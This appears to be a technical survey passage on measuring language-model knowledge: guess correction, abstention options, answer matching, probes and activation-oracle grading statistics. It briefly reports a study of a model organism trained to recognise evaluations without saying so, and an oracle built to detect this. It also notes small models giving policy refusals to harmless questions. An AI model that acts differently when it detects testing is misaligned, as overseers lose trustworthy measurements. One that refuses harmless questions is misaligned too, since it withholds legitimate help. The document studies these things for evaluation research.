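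Machcha and colleagues also report that adding an option to abstain increased uncertainty much more than removing the clue did. They measured uncertainty by the number of options in the conformal set, which can grow simply because the list is longer. For GPT-4o mini with the step-by-step prompt, adding the option increased the average set by exactly one, from 5.71 options to 6.71. The sets apparently contained the whole list both times, so the increase is not evidence of any change in the model.

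Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the right answer from medical questions and added the option "I abstain". They described the choice as critical to safety, with consequences for patients. State-of-the-art models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers also hid the question and the models could only guess. Giving a model the option to abstain therefore doesn't make its answers much better evidence of knowledge.

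### Abstaining on invented questions and on real ones

Meng and colleagues tested abstention with 1,080 questions. Of these, 867 came from public question sets and had an answer, while the other 213 had none. Many of these 213 concerned invented people, prizes or medical records, and some left out the information needed to choose an answer. The models could answer, say that they didn't know, or refuse on policy grounds.

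| Model | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on questions without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 0.1% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% | 33% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 6% | 92% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 44% | 4% | 94% |

Qwen3-8B would be the best model by the last column alone. Meng and colleagues rank it third because they count its abstentions on answerable questions as unnecessary. That is a little harsh, because abstaining is right when a model doesn't know the answer, even if the question has one.

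For knowledge labels, the comparison between the two abstention columns matters more. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the questions without an answer. It failed to give the right answer to 52% of the answerable questions but abstained on only 6%, so it declined at most 11% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. For Mistral the figure is at most 6%. The grading required a close match with a listed answer, so some of these failures may be right answers in other words, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Both models mostly declined questions about things that don't exist but answered questions about real things they didn't know, which are the questions that produce lucky hits.

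The models may have recognized the invented questions by their style. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on short sequences of letters and words. Given one question with an answer and one without, it ranked them correctly 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" were typical of the questions without an answer. The researchers treat this result as a warning about what their test measures.

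Qwen3-8B abstained on six times as many answerable questions as Qwen3.5-9B but was only slightly more accurate on the ones it answered (54% versus 51%). They are different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it doesn't support the idea that Qwen3-8B was filtering out its guesses.

Small changes in the prompt had large effects. With a shorter version of the instructions, Llama-3-8B abstained on 73% rather than 11% of the questions without an answer, and its accuracy on the others fell from 41% to 37%. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a policy refusal to two thirds of the questions, nearly all of which must have been harmless. When the prompt instead had markers at the beginning and end of the question and of the reply, Qwen2.5-1.5B abstained on 94% of the questions without an answer and 69% of those with one. An evaluator who counted refusals as "I don't know" would have judged this model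 very cautious in both cases.

### "None of the above" and the wording of the option

A model that chooses "None of the above" asserts that every listed option is wrong, whereas choosing "I don't know" asserts nothing about the options. Ruling out every option takes more knowledge than picking the best one.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions, replacing the right answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". They left up to three or four wrong options beside the phrase and told the models when to choose it. On difficult clinical cases with three wrong options, where random guessing would pick the phrase 25% of the time, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. The averages over all models ranked the phrases in the same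 order. With only one wrong option, the models chose "I need assistance" 36% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Success rates below chance are hard to explain by ignorance alone. They suggest a bias against the phrase "None of the above", which Guo and colleagues attribute to training that rewards models for being helpful. Such a bias changes the guess rate. Suppose an evaluator replaces one distractor on each question with the phrase, and the model never picks it when guessing. The model then guesses among three options, and gets 200 of the 600 unknown questions in the running example right by luck instead of 150. If the evaluator adds the phrase as a fifth option instead, the model still gets 150 right by luck, but the usual formula with g = 1/5 gives an estimate of 438 known facts when the true number is 400.

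Models can also be biased towards an option like "I don't know" or "None of the above", as Qwen2.5-7B was on the clinical questions. If a model chooses "I don't know" when it knows the answer, the test misses a fact the model knows. A bias towards "None of the above" can have the same effect, and can also produce correct answers by chance if that option is sometimes the right answer.

Guo and colleagues then offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together. They told the models to choose "None of the above" if they could rule out all the other answers and "I don't know" if they were unsure. The models chose "I don't know" on only 5–9% of the questions, depending on the set, and a wrong answer on 52–71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

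Only four of the 17 models behaved as one would expect, with the new option drawing answers away from both of the others. The rest almost never chose "I don't know", but their balance between wrong answers and "None of the above" shifted, in different directions. For GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning, wrong answers rose by seven points on one question set and fell by six on another. Without the reasoning, they fell by two and rose by three.

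The results are too mixed to support the stronger claim in the paper's summary that including "I don't know" increases wrong answers. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions from each set, at a setting with some randomness, so a shift of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The shifts of 10 to 30 points in small models are harder to attribute to chance. They mean that the option can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't choose it, so a label from a test with the option may not hold for the same test without it.

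Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking every question both with and without the option not to answer. If the model answers correctly without the option but abstains with it, the evaluator can set the question aside as doubtful. This avoids labeling a known fact "not known" because the model tends to pick a particular phrase.

### Scoring the whole distribution

Both a threshold and an abstention lead to a yes-or-no decision, and both ignore where the rest of the probability went. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that uses all of it. The list of options includes "I don't know", and the score is

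DCS = (l_c · p_c − l_w · P_W) · (1 − p_idk),

where p_c is the probability of the right option, P_W the total for the wrong ones and p_idk the probability of "I don't know". The weights l_c and l_w are normally both 1. They play the part of the reward and the penalty, so setting l_w to 3 again asks for 75% confidence.

Burns compares two models that both assign 40% probability to the right option. One assigns 59% to wrong options and 1% to "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The other assigns 21% to wrong options and 39% to "I don't know", and scores +0.12. Both would get a full point under ordinary accuracy. In another example, a model that guesses correctly by luck assigns 26% to the right option and 24% or 25% to each of the others. It scores −0.47, while a model that assigns 96% to the right option scores +0.92.

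For a single label, this score has the advantage of depending less on luck than accuracy does. The model that gave 27% to option C on the question about the singer scores −0.46, assuming it put nothing on "I don't know". If the singer had signed with the company in option D instead, the model would have scored −0.52. That is a difference of 0.06, whereas accuracy would have dropped from one to zero.

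The score is harder to interpret as a measure of a whole model, because a low score can come from a model that knows little and doesn't use "I don't know", without any false confidence. Burns adapted 12 tests and ran six models on them. On half of the tests every model scored below zero, and the highest score on any test was 0.19, from a model with 68% accuracy on that test. Burns takes the negative scores as a sign of a strong tendency to hallucinate. But a model that doesn't know the answer and accurately reflects this by spreading its probability evenly scores −0.5 with four options and −0.8 with ten. The model in the running example would average just +0.10 if it gave full probability to the 400 answers it knows and 25% to each option on the rest.

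Like a threshold, the score doesn't distinguish a confident guess from knowledge. A model that gives Poland 90% because of an engineer's name, and spreads the other 10% over the wrong countries, scores +0.80 if the engineer was born in Poland. It would get the same score if it gave those probabilities because it had learned where the engineer was born.

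## Asking without the options

On a four-option test, lucky guesses are common because the right answer is already in the prompt. In a free-response test, the model has to produce the answer, and a blind guess at a singer's record label almost never succeeds. Letter preferences and clues in the options also disappear. But the answers are harder to grade, and the test misses some facts that the model would have recognized in a list.

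### From options to a reference answer

Chandak and colleagues call their version of this method answer matching. The evaluator first keeps only the questions that make sense without their options and have a single right answer. The evaluator then gives the model each question without the options, and the model writes a reply. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reply and the test's right answer, and checks whether the reply matches that answer.

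The matcher's instructions require a reply to contain at least as much information as the reference answer. "Labrador" passes when the reference is "dog", for example, and for a question about what the Earth's core is made of, "iron and nickel" would pass but "metal" would fail. Numbers may differ from the reference by up to 1%. Because the matcher has a reference answer to compare with each reply, its task is usually easier than judging replies without one.

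Comparing the texts letter by letter would take less computation but be unreliable. When Gekhman and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, exact comparison missed between 60% and 81% of the right ones, depending on the type of question. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the wrong answer "Paris" resembles the reference more closely than the right answer, "RATP Group". The paper restricts the model's output to a list of possible entities, which improved accuracy for every model tested. However, such a list is still a set of options, though much longer than the one in a multiple-choice question.

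Many multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for asking without their options. DeepSeek-V3 rated about 5,500 of the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro as clearly answerable without options. Chandak and colleagues sampled 800 of these, and two human annotators agreed that 493 were specific enough and had only one right answer. In GPQA-Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA, 126 of 198 questions passed. Law, history and psychology lost the most questions, so a free-response test made this way covers a different mix of facts from the original.

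### Agreement with the true grade

To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues used the hardest problems in MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check by fixed rules. They measured how well each method agreed with the program using Scott's π,

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the share of answers on which two gradings agree. P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two gradings mark fractions p and q of the answers as correct, and h is the average of p and q, then

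P_e = h² + (1 − h)².

π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Plain agreement can be misleading. If 70% of the answers are right, a grader that marks every answer correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is −0.18.

In the running example, the multiple-choice result matches what the model knows on 850 of 1,000 questions. With p = 0.55 and q = 0.40, P_e is 0.50 and π is 0.70. Even guessing on 600 questions therefore leaves fairly good agreement. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH were more extreme:

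| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Most probable option text, options hidden | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Separate true-or-false verdict on each option | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging replies without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching replies to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching replies to the reference | 0.98 |

About 85% of the errors in ordinary multiple choice were false positives, problems that the model got right with the options and wrong without them. Since the model solved about 52% of the problems without options, a π of 0.26 implies that the two results differed on about 34% of problems, and that 29% of all problems were false positives. The model therefore picked the right option on roughly 60% of the problems it failed to solve without options, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options.

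One likely reason is that models can use the list to detect a wrong answer. Chandak and colleagues observed that models often solve a multiple-choice problem as if it had no options, then try again or check each option if their result isn't listed. This makes the replies longer, so answer matching costs about the same as multiple choice, even with the matcher included.

The contrast between 0.26 and 0.97 is somewhat unfair to multiple choice, because the matcher and the program graded the same replies, while the multiple-choice answers came from a separate attempt with a different prompt. If a model solves a problem only half the time, two attempts will often differ even when the grading is perfect.

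MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond have answers in ordinary language, which no simple program can check. Two of the researchers therefore graded about 800 replies from four models on each test, using web searches and calculators. Recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Models judging without a reference did worse, and in over 80% of their errors, the strongest ones accepted a wrong reply. The human graders also compared replies with the reference answer, so these results are good evidence that models can do the matching, but weaker evidence about whether a matching reply reflects knowledge.

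The researchers also did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague reply or one that gave several answers. The evaluator should ask for one answer and reject replies such as "Warsaw or Kraków".

Removing the options also changed which models looked best. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, while several GPT models rose. But the ranking stayed the same in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), where six chatbots answered questions about one day's news, giving 850 pairs of answers with and without options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 70–71%, depending on which of three models graded the replies. Six chatbots is a small sample, and a stable ranking is little help in labeling what each model knows, since at least 16% of the answers went from right to wrong.

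### Guessing when no options are shown

Free response lowers the guess rate most when there are many possible answers and none is especially common. Gekhman and colleagues sorted 24 types of question by this criterion. They considered spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels hard to guess, and professions, capitals, countries and languages easier. There are only about 200 capitals, for example, and a few professions account for many people.

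The running example shows how much this matters. The second column gives illustrative guess rates for the 600 questions the model can't answer:

| Question asks for | Guess rate | Lucky hits | Lucky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record label | 1% | 6 | 1.5% |
| A profession | 20% | 120 | 23% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 300 | 43% |

A yes-or-no question has the same two answers whether or not the prompt lists them. Nananukul and Kejriwal left one of their four medical tests out of the free-response comparison because its answers were always yes, no or maybe.

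Nationality is similar, because a model can often guess it from a person's name even when the four options are hidden. Gekhman and colleagues classify birthplaces as hard to guess, but that seems too optimistic when the name sounds Polish and the reference answer is Warsaw. Such questions still need the test with invented names.

A correct free response can also depend on the question's wording. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, asked 16 models for the same facts and calculations in different wordings, formats, contexts and languages. One model correctly placed the municipality of Acolman in Mexico, then placed it in Pakistan when the context changed. The researchers chose this example after seeing the error, but the problem is common. They took the questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly in their original form and divided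 them by how much the model's activations shifted between versions. On further versions, its accuracy was 84% for the questions with smaller shifts and 66% for those with larger shifts. Some of the answers it then got wrong may originally have been guesses, and others may be facts it can recall only in certain contexts.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but doesn't write

The opposite error is labeling a fact "not known" because the model fails to write it. Gekhman and colleagues measured this by ranking pairs of right and wrong answers, as in the Volvo example. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal states ranks significantly more pairs correctly than any score based on its output probabilities.

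They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions. On 64% of questions, the reference answer was missing from a model's sampled answers, so they added it. They then compared a linear probe trained on other questions with the model's probability of writing each answer, both unadjusted and adjusted for length, and with its probability of giving the verdict "True".

The probe ranked more pairs correctly than the best output score did for every model and type of question. Its advantage averaged 40%, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, it ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no other wording of the right answer had appeared. The models' default answers were right on only 21% of questions, so for every three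 facts that a free-response test found, it missed about one that the probe ranked perfectly.

The probe's training may have inflated these figures. Its positive examples were default answers that matched the reference exactly, while its negative examples were wrong answers sampled at a temperature of 2, which produces more unusual text. The probe may have learned partly to give well-formed names higher scores. That would help it rank a reference answer above odd samples, but probably not above the model's own wrong default answer, which is also well formed.

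A broader objection is that much supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "YES" every time, so it was right on exactly half. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, but ranking them by the gap between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" was right 89% of the time. Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A misplaced cutoff can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, though, because they compared answers to the same question, and a general bias towards "True" would raise the scores of right and wrong answers alike.

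Evidence also comes from larger models, without probes. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26–34% of them.

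These definitions create some of the gap, because "encoded" required only one success on either of two tasks, while "known" required success on all four questions. The comparison between formats is more convincing. Nearly all the models did worse on the reversed questions when they had to write the answer, but none did clearly worse when they could choose it from a list.

When models trained to reason were allowed to do so before replying, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. Allowing reasoning therefore helps an evaluator miss fewer facts, though the model may infer a few answers it never learned.

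### Formats between a list and a blank

Some formats keep the options but make them less helpful. In one, the model sees each option separately and must say whether it is correct. The model passes if it accepts the right option and rejects all the others. If it accepts each of four options at random with probability y, it passes with probability y(1 − y)³, which is at most about 10.5%. In the running example, that is at most about 63 lucky hits instead of 150.

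But this format can miss many known facts. GPT-4o often accepted wrong options even on questions it had answered correctly in every order. The small model that always answered "YES" would never pass. On MATH, the format gave almost the same accuracy as answer matching, 50% compared with 52%, but a π of 0.43 implies that the two methods disagreed on about 28% of the problems, so many of the format's labels were wrong.

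Hanna and Feng instead asked models to rate each option from 0 to 100 and took the highest-rated option as the answer. This avoids a fixed cutoff, but the models mostly gave multiples of five, so options often tied. On MMLU, the tie-breaking rule decided whether the answer counted as correct on 21% of questions for Llama-3.1-8B and 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. An evaluator should treat ties as undecided. The method also fails on options such as "all of the above", which a model can't judge without seeing the other options. On the 78 questions with such an option, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than in the ordinary format.

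They also had models write an answer without seeing the options, and a language model then matched it to one of them. With this method, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's MMLU answers that changed when the options were reordered fell from 20% to 13%, with almost no change in accuracy. However, if the matcher has to choose an option, a vague reply can be scored as correct by luck. For example, if a model is asked what the Earth's core is made of and replies "a metal", iron is the obvious option to choose. The matcher should be able to reject all the options.

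Adding distractors lowers the rate of blind guessing, but the new options can bring clues of their own, as they did in MMLU-Pro.

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) replaces one randomly chosen option with "None of the above". If this removes the right answer, "None of the above" becomes correct, and a model that merely picks the least incorrect option will fail. The method works only if the other options are wrong. When a question asks for the best answer, removing that answer makes the second-best one correct, so *WiCkeD* leaves such questions, about 20% of MMLU, unchanged.

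The average accuracy of 18 open models fell by about 12 points. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 75% to 55% and Llama-3.1-70B from 77% to 67%, so the gap between them grew from 2 points to 12. Elhady and colleagues conclude that noticing that the right answer is missing takes extra reasoning.

A model that avoids choosing "None of the above" could show a similar drop. If the model in the running example never chose it, it would lose the 100 known answers that the phrase had replaced. On the 600 unknown questions, it would guess among the other three options, which would include the right answer on 450 questions, so it would still get 150 lucky hits. Its score would fall by ten percentage points, from 550 correct answers to 450, entirely because of questions whose answers it knew. WiCkeD is therefore better as a second test of an answer than as a replacement for the original test.

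### Combining the two formats

For questions that make sense without options, the evaluator can ask both ways and compare the results. Suppose that the model in the running example fails to write 60 of the 400 facts it knows, and that 12 of its 150 lucky hits are popular answers that it would also write unaided:

| Result | Facts the model knows | Facts it doesn't know | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
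| Right in both formats | 340 | 12 | Known |
| Right only with the options | 60 | 138 | Undecided |
| Wrong in both formats | 0 | 450 | Not known |

Only 3% of the answers labeled "known" are lucky guesses, compared with 27% on the ordinary test. Labeling the undecided group "known" would add 138 wrong labels, and labeling it "not known" would add 60. In a real test, a model will also get some questions right only without the options. Those deserve a manual check, since the cause may be a preference for certain answer letters, a second correct option or an error by the matcher.

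The evaluator can shrink the undecided group by repeating those questions with the options in the three other cyclic orders. This removes only guesses that change between orders. If the model may be guessing the same option text each time, the questions it answers correctly in every order should stay undecided.

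## Grading an activation reader when some labels are guesses

Suppose a perfect activation reader outputs "known" for exactly the 400 questions in the running example whose answers the model knows. The ordinary test labels 550 questions "known" because it also counts 150 lucky guesses. Graded against those labels, the reader appears to miss 150 of the 550 questions, or 27%. It outputs "not known" for the other 600 questions, and a quarter of those outputs conflict with the labels.

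### What wrong labels do to a score

A reader's sensitivity is the share of questions labeled "known" for which it reports "known". Its specificity is the share of questions labeled "not known" for which it reports "not known". The perfect reader has a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 100%. A reader that reports "known" for every question has a sensitivity of 100%, so an evaluator who looked only at sensitivity would prefer it.

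Many activation readers produce a score instead of a verdict, and evaluators often grade these with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a random question labeled "known" gets a higher score than a random question labeled "not known", with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a useless one. If a reader gives only two scores, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity.

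To find the effect of lucky hits, take one random question with each label. With probability 1 − λ, the model really knows the answer to the one labeled "known", and the reader ranks the pair correctly with probability A, its true AUROC. With probability λ, that question is a lucky hit, so the model knows neither answer. If lucky hits are unrelated to the reader's score, each question is then equally likely to have the higher score. Therefore

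observed AUROC = (1 − λ)A + λ/2.

The perfect reader measures 0.73 + 0.14 = 0.86. In general, lucky hits shrink a reader's lead over 0.5 by the fraction λ:

| Labels from | Lucky share | Perfect reader measures | Reader with a true AUROC of 0.80 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 27% | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Same model, ten options | 13% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Four options, 90% accuracy | 4% | 0.98 | 0.79 |

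Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. Let μ be the fraction of "not known" labels that belong to facts the model knows. Some pairs now contain two known facts, and in a few the labels are the wrong way round. Adding up all the cases gives

observed AUROC = (1 − λ − μ)A + (λ + μ)/2.

If a faulty parser records the wrong letter for 30 of the 400 known answers, λ is 150/520, μ is 30/480, and the perfect reader's score drops to 0.82.

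The same equation follows from a result in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019). As long as λ + μ is below 1, wrong labels of this kind don't change the ranking of readers, but they shrink the measured gaps between them, which makes the gaps harder to detect. In the running example, a true difference of 0.05 between two readers is measured as 0.036.

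Wrong labels can do more harm in training than in grading. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that training on corrupted labels leads to the same best ranking as training on clean ones if the loss function is symmetric, meaning that the losses for a score and for its negative add up to a constant. The logistic loss, which researchers commonly use to fit linear probes, doesn't have this property. Lucky guesses among the training examples could therefore make the probe itself worse, as well as lowering its measured performance.

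### When lucky hits follow popularity

The correction fails if the reader's score is related to whether the model guesses correctly. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions ask for the nationality of people whose names suggest it, and the other 500 ask for record labels. The model knows 200 answers of each kind and guesses the rest, correctly 95% of the time for nationality and 25% of the time for record labels. It then makes 285 correct guesses on nationality and 75 on record labels, so 760 questions are marked "known" and 240 "not known".

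Compare the perfect reader with one that only detects the type of question and reports "known" for every nationality:

| Reader | Agrees with the labels | Observed AUROC | True AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what the model knows | 640 of 1,000 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Reports "known" for every nationality | 710 of 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The useless reader scores higher on both measures. Correcting its AUROC for the lucky share of 47% gives 1.05, but an AUROC cannot exceed 1. A corrected value well above 1 therefore suggests that the reader's score tracks the lucky hits, though a milder case would give a plausible value and go unnoticed.

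Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study label errors whose frequency varies from item to item. Here, if q is the chance that the model knows the answer to a question and g is the guess rate for that question, the question is labeled "known" with probability q + g(1 − q). A question about nationality with q = 0.1 and g = 0.95 is labeled "known" 96% of the time, while a question about a record label with q = 0.8 and g = 0.25 is labeled "known" 85% of the time. A reader that ranked questions as well as possible by these labels would therefore put the nationality question first, even though the model is less likely to know its answer.

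Menon and colleagues prove that some errors of this kind don't change the ranking, roughly those that are most common where the true label is most uncertain. Errors caused by popularity may not fit this pattern, because an answer can be easy to guess even when the model certainly doesn't know it. Evaluators can use invented subjects or a filter like PRISM to find such questions and remove or flag them, and can calculate the AUROC separately for each question type. In the example, the reader that detects only the question type has an AUROC of 0.50 within each type.

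### Keeping only the easy questions

Strict labeling rules let through fewer lucky guesses, but they can make an activation reader look more accurate than it is. An evaluator who keeps only the questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong discards the cases that are hardest to judge.

For illustration, suppose the model knows 250 facts firmly and 150 shakily. It has no idea about 350 of the other questions and can rule out some options on 250. A reader ranks pairs of these questions correctly at the following rates:

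| | No idea | Can rule out some options |
|---|---|---|
| Firm fact | 98% | 85% |
| Shaky fact | 85% | 55% |

The AUROC is 0.98 on only the firm facts and the questions the model answers at chance, and 0.85 on all 1,000 questions. Every label in this example is correct, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of questions.

Extreme questions may also differ in ways other than whether the model knows the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out that many test sets combine easy facts with events after the model's training data ends. A probe can then separate right from wrong answers by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Kazei therefore added 153 questions about obscure older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. Qwen3-1.7B failed on about two thirds of these, so a probe could no longer separate right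 from wrong answers by date alone.

An evaluator should publish separate scores for the loose labels, which count every correct answer as "known", and the strict ones. The discarded questions have no labels, so the evaluator can't calculate an AUROC for them, but should report how many there were and how often the reader classified them as "known". If a reader scores far better on the strict labels than on the loose ones, even after the loose score is corrected for guessing, the strict set is probably too easy.

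### Lucky guesses by the reader

The reader can also be right by chance. If an evaluator asks which of four options the model will choose, a reader that guesses uniformly at random is right a quarter of the time. Asking for a free-text answer removes most of this luck, but the answer can leave out information that the reader has.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared the two formats on a task from Karvonen and colleagues. For each oracle there were twenty copies of a model, each trained to give hints about one secret word without ever writing it. The oracle received activations from a copy and had to name its word. In the forced-choice version, the researchers scored each of the 20 candidate words by its probability under the oracle and took the highest. Each oracle answered 6,000 times in each format:

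| Oracle for | Free text | Forced choice | Forced choice, adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% |

Forced choice multiplied accuracy by 1.3 to 2.7. Luck explains little of the gain, as the last column shows using the usual correction with g = 1/20. A bias toward particular words couldn't explain it either, because each word was correct equally often.

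Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to competition between possible replies. In free text, generic words such as "secret" and "password" take probability away from the right word. Even when none of 20 free-text samples contained the secret word, the oracles picked it about a quarter of the time in forced choice. An evaluator who graded only the free text would have greatly underestimated what these oracles detected. But forced choice requires a list of candidates, so its score doesn't apply when an investigator has no idea what to look for.

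The AUROC also depends on the score used to compute it. When the oracles stated their confidence as a number, the AUROC for separating their right answers from wrong ones was between 0.40 and 0.53. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. With the forced-choice probabilities, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96.

Activation readers can also favor an option because of its position, so an evaluator should ask every forced-choice question with the options in both orders and average the scores. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, included this average when they asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They had trained the model to add a special symbol to its response when it recognized a test, which gave them a label for each prompt.

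Donnelly and colleagues' results also show why the scoring method should be chosen before the grading. They had 18 ways of scoring the oracle, which differed in layer, prompt and order. The best one named deployment first and had a median AUROC of 0.63 over four benchmarks. The same model without its oracle training scored 0.36 by that method, but 0.58 when they chose the best of the 18 methods for it too. Reversing the scores that gave 0.36 would have given 0.64. They conclude that the oracle training added at most a little information.

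### Agreement between the reader and the model

When a reader predicts the model's answers, an evaluator can correct their agreement for chance. If the model chooses option i with frequency p_i and the reader predicts it with frequency r_i, independent choices would agree on a fraction

P_e = Σ p_i r_i

of the questions. Putting this P_e into the earlier formula for Scott's π gives a corrected agreement called Cohen's kappa. If both choose A, B, C and D 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, P_e is 30% instead of 25%. An observed agreement of 65% then gives a kappa of 0.50.

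Chance-corrected agreement statistics can differ widely when one verdict is rare. Donnelly and colleagues use Gwet's AC1 to check a language-model judge against a human. For two categories, AC1 sets chance agreement to 2h(1 − h), where h is the average rate of "yes". The judge and the human agreed on 47 of 50 texts and said "yes" to 35 and 32 of them, so h is 0.67 and AC1 is 0.89. Scott's π is 0.86 for the same data. If an activation reader and a set of labels each have 95 "known" verdicts out of 100 but never agree on a "not known", they agree on 90 questions. AC1 is still 0.89, but π is −0.05. For an evaluator who cares about detecting ignorance, π is the better choice here, and reporting sensitivity and specificity is an alternative.

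None of these statistics removes agreement that arises because the reader and the model both tend to choose the popular option. In the earlier example where the popular option is right half the time, the model chooses it on all 600 questions that it guesses and 200 that it knows, or 800 of the 1,000. A reader that always names the popular option therefore agrees with the model 80% of the time without using any activations. If the popular options are spread evenly over the letters, P_e is 25% and kappa is 0.73.

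An evaluator can check for this directly by running the reader without the model's activations, or with activations from another question. Lek and colleagues use a version of the second method for written explanations. A judge answers a question twice, once using the right explanation and once using an explanation from a closely related text that has a different answer. If the texts are "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", an explanation that mentions only that a book was lent gives no advantage. For knowledge labels, the evaluator could swap the activations for two equally obscure singers signed to different record labels.

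This control also addresses the reader's own knowledge. An activation oracle is usually a retrained copy of the model it examines, so it probably knows many of the same facts. If the activations only reveal which singer the question is about, the oracle might supply the record label from its own memory. Swapping singers would catch an oracle that ignores the activations, but not one that uses them to identify the singer and then recalls the label. To catch the second kind, the evaluator needs a case where the two models' knowledge differs, such as a fact added only to the examined model.

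### Question difficulty

The facts a model knows tend to be about famous subjects, so a reader can predict the labels fairly well by detecting whether a question is hard. Such a reader may help predict errors, but its output isn't evidence that it detects whether the model knows a particular fact.

The training data can encourage this. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model's own answers are mostly right when it knows the fact and wrong when it doesn't. A probe trained on these answers may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer to the question, instead of whether a given answer is correct. They therefore trained on a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, using only questions whose answers the model probably knew. This removes differences between questions from the comparison. They argue for this method but did not test whether the ordinary one would have done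 worse.

But with four-option questions, the model would have guessed the right answer to 27% of the training questions in the running example, and pairs of answers to those questions would not help train a probe.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, measured how much difficulty can contribute. The model answered logic questions with "True", "False" or "Unknown", and a probe read its activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before it had stated an answer. The probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.76 whether the answer would be right. The model's confidence in its own tokens gave an AUROC of 0.52, so the activations seemed to add a lot.

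A second set of 1,164 questions included a stronger comparison, which combined token confidence with six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. This combination had an AUROC of 0.68, the same as the probe. Adding the activations raised it to 0.73, but the 95% range for the increase (−0.01 to 0.11) included zero.

Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with a range of 64% to 83%. It detected something beyond difficulty, but that may have been something simple. In later checks, the probe did well mainly when the model went on to state its wrong answer earlier than its right one, and a classifier that read only the words did about as well. On a set of school mathematics problems, the probe was right in 53% of pairs, which is compatible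 with chance. The logic questions had only three options, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky, which would pull the result on those questions toward 50%.

A within-question comparison suits readers that judge individual answers. It isn't possible when the label applies to the whole question, as knowledge labels do. The evaluator then has to compare the reader with a classifier given only the question.

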